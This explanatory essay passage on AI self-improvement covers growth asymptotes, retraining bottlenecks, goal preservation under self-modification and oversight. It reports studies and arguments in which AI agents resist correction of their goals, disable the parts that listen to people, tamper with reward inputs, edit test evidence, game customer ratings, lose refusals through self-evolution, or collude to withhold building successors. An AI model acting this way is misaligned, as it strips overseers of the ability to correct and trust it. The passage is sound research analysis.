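The most extreme kind has a vertical asymptote, meaning that the curve passes every finite level before a certain date. The continuous equation always produces one when the exponent on *A* is above 1. But if each cycle takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many cycles can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total by that date is finite however fast the gains grow.

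Ord proves that growth in separate cycles reaches a vertical asymptote only if it meets two conditions:

- The generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time.
- The gains add up to more than any finite amount.

Generation time has to fall towards zero, and it has to fall quickly. The table compares how long a given number of cycles takes in three series that each start with a one-year cycle.

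| Cycles completed | Every cycle takes 1 year | Cycle *n* takes 1/*n* years | Each cycle takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 years | 2.9 years | just under 2 years |
| 1,000 | 1,000 years | 7.5 years | just under 2 years |
| 1 million | 1 million years | 14.4 years | just under 2 years |

In the second series, generation time approaches zero but the total time still grows without limit, so the curve has no vertical asymptote. In the third, 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds two years, so infinitely many cycles fit into that time. Even a fixed gain of one point per cycle would then exceed every finite level within two years. If the gains also halved each cycle, the total gain would stay below a fixed limit.

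Small differences in timing can therefore outweigh huge differences in improvement. In one of Ord's examples, cycle *n* takes 1/*n* years and multiplies ability by 2<sup>*A*</sup>, where *A* is the current ability. Ability grows extraordinarily fast, but it has no asymptote. In another example, cycle *n* takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> years and adds only 1/*n* points to ability. All of these cycles fit into about 101 years, and ability passes every finite level by then.

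Ray Solomonoff described a process of this kind in 1985. Suppose AI researchers run on computer chips and design faster ones. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and the series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four years. But a factory can't build a new kind of chip in a microsecond, so the real doublings would fall behind this schedule long before the intervals became that short.

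Ord considers a lower limit on generation time very likely. Suppose the first cycle takes 12 months, each later one is 10% shorter, and every cycle makes the AI 20% better. Without a limit, infinitely many cycles would fit into ten years. If no cycle can take less than three months, the process reaches that limit after 14 cycles, or about seven years and nine months. From then on, the AI completes four cycles a year and improves by a factor of 1.2<sup>4</sup>, or about 2.1, every year. Growth has risen from 20% a year to more than 100%, and it continues exponentially at that rate until something else limits it.

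A rising growth rate doesn't show that an asymptote is coming. If ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would grow faster than exponentially but remain finite at every date, because each cycle would still take a month.

### Retraining and scarce compute

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. We can't infer the generation time from the gaps between them, because the company may have started one model before the previous one was ready to help build it. Ord suggests that policymakers could require companies to report their generation times, with separate figures for initial training and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

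Even if AI did all the other work instantly, retraining would still take time. Speeding up only the retraining also has a limited effect, because the other work still takes time. Suppose a cycle takes 120 days, with 90 for training and 30 for planning and testing. If better algorithms halve the training time in every cycle, the next two cycles take 75 and 52.5 days. No cycle can take less than 30 days, so the cycle can become at most four times as fast. To go further, a company would have to automate planning and testing or do less of them. Cutting testing would be tempting, but it would remove the step that catches bad changes.

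A company with a fixed amount of compute also has to choose how to use a better algorithm. If the algorithm halves the compute needed for a given result, the company can shorten the cycle by training an equally good model in half the time, or it can train a better model in the same time. To train a better model in half the time, it needs a larger gain in efficiency or more chips.

Experiments need compute too. If a laboratory has enough chips for 100 large experiments a month, it can't run more of them just because AI proposes ten times as many ideas. The AI has to choose better experiments, reduce the compute each one needs, or learn more from small ones. This may partly explain why staff who reported a twelvefold gain worked at a company whose progress only doubled.

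METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in this conclusion. The finding that faster growth in compute didn't cause the acceleration also doesn't show that progress would have continued at the same pace with a fixed number of chips, because compute was still growing.

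People who expect a faster cycle have several replies to the problem of retraining. One is that AI can make training faster. Ord discusses a version of this argument by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in which each generation of AI slightly reduces the time needed to train the next. He notes that they don't expect such improvements to continue forever, and he thinks training time would eventually stop falling.

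Another reply is to leave the weights unchanged and improve the scaffold, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Ord estimates that feedback loops take seconds for a better scaffold, months for better initial training, and decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research, so he expects their gains to run out soon if the rest stays fixed. That fits the scaffold experiments, in which scores rose a lot but people ended the runs long before anyone could tell where the gains would stop. An agent could also write itself specialised tools, such as a program for solving logic problems, which would give it abilities its weights don't provide, without any training.

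Continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its weights as it works, would remove the need to start again each time. It would shorten the cycle more than a new scaffold could, since it changes the model itself. One obstacle is that the model in SEAL's experiments gradually got worse at what it had learned before when it kept its updates. A company would also have to keep testing the model as it changed, and tests take time no matter how the weights are updated.

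Progress can become hard to manage even if none of these limits is very high. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast and then never speeds it up again. Progress would follow its usual curve, without exploding or approaching an asymptote, but people would have one year to deal with changes that would otherwise have taken ten.

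## What happens to a system's goals when it changes itself

The faster AI research goes, the less time people have to notice that a new system has different goals from the last one. The risk of such a change depends partly on how systems are modified. A Gödel machine evaluates every rewrite by its current utility function, so it can adopt a new goal only if doing so serves the old one. Gradient descent lowers a loss without checking whether the resulting goals serve the previous ones.

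### Why a system might protect its goals

Schmidhuber lets a Gödel machine rewrite even its utility function and target theorem, provided that the new versions are provably better according to the old ones, which is rarely the case. Suppose the machine's utility is the number of chess games it wins. If it switched to counting checkers wins, it would stop playing chess and win no more chess games. With sound axioms, it can't prove that the switch is an improvement.

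The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made a similar argument about advanced AI of almost any design (*The Basic AI Drives*, 2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008). A capable system can foresee that changing its own program will affect everything it does afterwards, and it judges those effects by its current goals. A later version with different goals would usually do less to achieve the current ones, so the system has a reason to avoid such a change and to stop anyone else from making it. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a chess robot resists people who want it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

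Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes one exception, which involves deterrence. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of being attacked by a rival and would lose 100 units of utility if attacked. Its expected loss is 50. The system could visibly give itself a new goal of punishing attackers, which lowers the chance of attack to 5%. If punishing an attacker loses it another 40 units, the expected loss is now 0.05 × 140 = 7, so the change is an improvement by the old utility function. But if the rival attacks anyway, the system will lose those 40 units by taking revenge, which is a waste by its old utility function. A system that judges changes by its current goals may therefore still change those goals.

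### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out which agents the argument applies to. In their model, each action can also replace the agent's utility function or its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The agent values a plan by the formula

E[*u*(*h*<sub>1</sub>) + γ*u*(*h*<sub>2</sub>) + γ²*u*(*h*<sub>3</sub>) + …],

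where *h*<sub>*k*</sub> is everything that has happened up to step *k*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The formula leaves two things open: which utility function *u* scores a later step, and whose policy the agent expects to be in charge by then.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose ten games remain and each win is worth 1. With its present goal the agent would win six. After the command, its later self would have no reason to play well and would win one. Ignoring γ, three kinds of agent value the options like this:

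| Agent | How it values the remaining games | Keep the goal | Run the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming that its later self will play as it would now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present function, predicting how its later self will really play | 6 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each of the three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to set its utility to the maximum at every step. In the worst case, its only remaining goal is then to survive and keep receiving that maximum. An ignorant agent gives the same value to two plans that differ only in a self-modification, so it may wreck itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also chooses actions that are optimal by the original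 utility function. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard had already argued that, under some common assumptions, agents won't choose to modify their utility functions. According to Everitt and colleagues, his proof shows only that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself, while theirs shows this for every optimal policy.

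A Gödel machine is realistic in this sense, since its target theorem uses the present utility function and accounts for what the rewritten program will do. But the theorem about realistic agents assumes an agent that knows what its modifications do and picks the best plan. A Gödel machine has to find a proof before it rewrites itself, and the Löbian obstacle can prevent it from proving that a new proof searcher will keep serving the goal.

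The theorem also doesn't stop the chess agent from changing the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. Schmidhuber's standard utility function adds up reward inputs, so a machine that uses it might prove that it should tamper with the source of those inputs. Omohundro proposes defining utility by events in the world, such as games actually won, instead of by a counter inside the machine. A Gödel machine would then need axioms that connect its inputs to those games.

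### A wrong goal lasts just as well

A realistic agent protects whatever utility function it starts with. If its designers wrote the wrong one and try to correct it, Everitt and colleagues expect the agent to resist.

Letting the agent learn its goal from people doesn't necessarily help. Suppose an office robot currently values a clear desk, and its designers intend it to revise this goal when people complain. Listening would lead to more cluttered desks, which are bad by its current goal, so it has a reason to disable the part that listens. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may turn itself into a non-learning agent in this way if learning changes its utility function.

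Proofs don't solve this problem because they concern only the utility function in the axioms. Suppose a cleaning robot's utility is the amount of dust it removes, and a new program removes 20% more dust by throwing out every paper on the desk. The target theorem can still be true and its proof valid.

If the designers had included a penalty for lost papers but no axioms about what happens to paper, the robot couldn't have proved that the new program was better and would have kept the old one. A missing fact about the world can block a rewrite if it affects utility, but leaving something people care about out of the utility function doesn't block it.

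### What gradient descent leaves unchecked

The gradient descent rule, *w*<sub>new</sub> = *w*<sub>old</sub> − η∇*L*, has no term for the network's present goals. Let *H*(*w*) be the share of harmful requests that a model helps with. For a small step, *H* changes by about

−η(∇*L* · ∇*H*),

where the dot means multiplying the two slopes for each weight and adding up the results. With two weights, let ∇*L* be (3, 1), ∇*H* be (−1, 2) and η be 0.01. The dot product is −3 + 2 = −1, so *H* rises by about 0.01, or one percentage point. The loss falls by about 0.1, so by its own measure the step is a success.

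With other slopes, *H* might fall or stay the same. Engineers can add *H* to the loss or test it after training. If they do neither, any effect on *H* is accidental.

### Measured decay in self-modifying agents

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured such accidents in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They tested systems before and after changes to their weights, memory or workflow (the steps an agent follows to handle a task). They also tested how safely agents build and reuse tools.

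The tests of changes to a model's weights included models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding tasks and learns by solving them. Every model tested gave fewer safe answers after training on data it had generated itself. In two 200-step runs with tests every ten steps, the decline was gradual. It occurred even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-generated training. A before-and-after comparison can't show whether the self-generated data caused the decline or whether any further training would have done the same.

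An agent can lose caution without any change to its weights. One coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds on ordinary programming tasks and wrote down strategies that had worked. With access to those notes, the agent refused far fewer requests for harmful code. In another experiment, a program spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow for coding tasks. The final workflow produced three answers and chose among them. It tended to choose more detailed answers, which could do more damage when the request was harmful.

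| What changed | Harmful requests refused before | After the change | After adding a caution to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson about success from its memory. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and how well they had gone. In one, a medical agent that had learned to reassure people told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Seven leading models of the time made no unsafe choices without the records, but with them the average rate of unsafe choices was 71.8%. The rate fell to 51.4% when the researchers prompted the models to treat memories only as references. Because the researchers wrote the records to test this effect, the figures don't measure how often agents would learn such lessons on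 their own.

In another experiment, a customer service agent built its own memory over 100 simulated conversations. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly became unsafe. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. This was one simulation with ten test questions at each check, but it shows that drift can be sudden.

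The results for tools are weaker evidence of drift. Across eight models, agents that built a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The results include no earlier version for comparison, so they show poor security judgement but not that self-modification made it worse.

All these tests measure behaviour, so a model that refuses less often may have lost a habit without gaining a new goal. Models released since 2025 may also be less affected. Still, the changes to memory and workflow have the same gap as gradient descent, because the agents kept what helped with their tasks and nothing checked whether they still refused harmful requests.

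### When an agent can no longer learn

If a system's behaviour drifts, people may be able to correct it with further training, as long as it can still learn from examples. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) studied when self-modification destroys that ability. They describe a "utility-learning tension", in which a change can raise the utility an agent uses to choose its modifications while removing the conditions it needs to learn reliably.

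The theorem uses a standard measure of flexibility, the VC dimension. This is the largest number of points for which a family of yes-or-no rules can match every possible pattern of answers. If each rule answers yes wherever a polynomial of degree *d* is positive, the VC dimension is *d* + 1. With degree 9, the family can match any answers at ten points, even random ones, so a perfect match on ten examples is no evidence that the rule will be right about an eleventh.

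The theorem applies when examples come independently from one fixed source. In that case, the family of all rules an agent could ever reach by modifying itself is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is at most some finite number *K*. "Learnable" means that, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough to find a rule nearly as good as the best in the family, whatever the source.

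A standard argument shows why a finite limit is necessary. Suppose there is no limit and the agent gets *m* examples. Choose 2*m* points that the family can label in every possible way, and label each one by a coin toss. The agent sees at most half of the points and can only guess the rest, so its average error is at least 25%. But some rule in the family gets every point right. Since this works for any *m*, no number of examples is always enough.

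An agent can cross this boundary through a series of steps that each look justified. If it raises *d* by one whenever this improves its fit, *d* can grow without limit. This can happen even though Wang and colleagues require their agent to prove that each change immediately raises its utility. A Gödel machine's target theorem also accounts for later effects, so the machine could reject such a change if its utility depended on future accuracy. To prove that an agent will keep going past every limit, Wang and colleagues also make the strong assumption that its utility function directly rewards flexibility.

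Wang and colleagues propose two gates that every change must pass. It must lower the error on separate test data by a set margin, and it must keep the agent within a family of limited VC dimension that people fixed in advance. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least some amount τ. If the error starts at 30%, the best possible is 10% and τ is two percentage points, the agent can make at most ten changes. The guarantee fails if the agent can weaken the gates. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring any new gate to preserve the same limit, but they don't claim to have fully solved the problem of protecting the gates.

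The theorem is about learning and doesn't mention goals, but *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) connects the two. Human ratings and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, correct a system only a limited number of times. If the system's flexibility grows without limit, it may satisfy every correction and still behave badly in the next case. The concern is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't show that this will happen. Large neural networks often learn well even though they are flexible enough to memorise their training data, so learning can still work in practice without a guarantee that covers every possible source of examples.

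### Would an AI refuse to build its successor?

An AI that cares about its goals might see these dangers too. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that it would then have good reason not to improve itself (Salib (2024), *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, first posted in 2023). He uses words such as "fear" only to describe how such a system would act. His argument has five premises:

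1. A highly capable system can have almost any goal.
2. Whatever its goal, it will tend to seek resources and resist being shut down.
3. It is hard to make a more capable system share one's own goal.
4. An AI able to improve itself will probably recognise this danger before it can solve it.
5. AIs that each want to avoid self-improvement can hold back together.

People already use the first three premises to argue that AI threatens humans. Salib applies the same premises to an AI and its successor, and concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most people assume. He predicts that AI progress will pause near human level if AIs get to decide.

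Salib defends the third premise against the objection that an AI could copy its goal into its successor, arguing that a copy can create a rival. If a paperclip-making AI gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, a stronger AI with a copy of that goal gets credit only for its own, and the two compete for steel. An AI that rewrites itself is also at risk, because its goals may drift in the process. Salib points out that, by Omohundro's argument, the new version would then want to keep its new goals rather than restore the original ones.

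Some improvements threaten a system's goal more than others. Running the same program on faster chips or replacing a routine with one that provably gives the same results barely threatens it. The threat is most plausible with retraining, because nobody can prove what the new weights will do.

Even if the danger is real, an AI might accept it. Suppose it expects to achieve *W* units of its goal if it doesn't build a successor, and *G* if it builds one that shares its goal. If the successor has a different goal, it achieves nothing. With probability *p* that the successor shares its goal, building is better when

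*pG* > *W*.

If *W* is 10 and *G* is 100, the AI should build the successor if *p* is above 10%. Salib's case is stronger if the AI can use the delay to learn how to pass on its goal. If waiting would raise *p* to 90% with little loss, *W* is close to 90, and an AI whose current *p* is 50% should wait.

The main objections challenge different parts of this calculation:

- **The AI may not care.** A hedonistic or ignorant agent doesn't do this calculation, and neither does an AI whose goals end with its current task. Salib thinks that roughly human-level intelligence is enough to recognise the danger. But if 99 AIs refuse and one doesn't, the one that keeps improving matters most.
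- **Competition may force it.** If a rival would soon take over anyway, waiting might achieve only 2 units, and a 3% chance of keeping the goal would justify building. Salib cites findings in algorithmic game theory which suggest that AIs can cooperate more easily than people do. Even so, the companies that train AI don't have to join the agreement.
- **The AI may solve the problem.** *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI trained by gradient descent might design a much more comprehensible one. That would raise *p* and remove the reason to wait. It would help people only if the goal being passed on was good for them.

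Salib's prediction has not been tested, because people still decide which models to train. Current models may also have no lasting goal that a successor could threaten.

### What an overseer can inspect

An overseer of a Gödel machine can read its axioms, its utility function, the proposed program and the proof. Schmidhuber lets the machine replace its axioms with theorems derived from them, but an overseer who keeps the original axioms and every proof can check each change in order. It is harder to judge whether the utility function describes what people want. The new program may also be too complicated for anyone to understand.

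With gradient descent, overseers can read the loss, the training code and the data, but the resulting weights contain no explicit statement of a goal. Salib wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to determine what subgoals a given AI had. Overseers therefore rely mostly on tests, which can miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 requests, a test of 1,000 random requests will miss it about 90% of the time. Overseers also have to repeat the test after every update and protect it from agents that can edit the evidence, as one Darwin Gödel Machine agent did.

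Memory and tools are easier to inspect because they consist of text and code. A person who read the customer service agent's memory might have noticed the link between refunds and ratings, while a test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. But a reader can still miss the problem. Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in popular software projects and asked six language models to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.28% of them. When prompted to check for danger first, it still refused only 69.0%.
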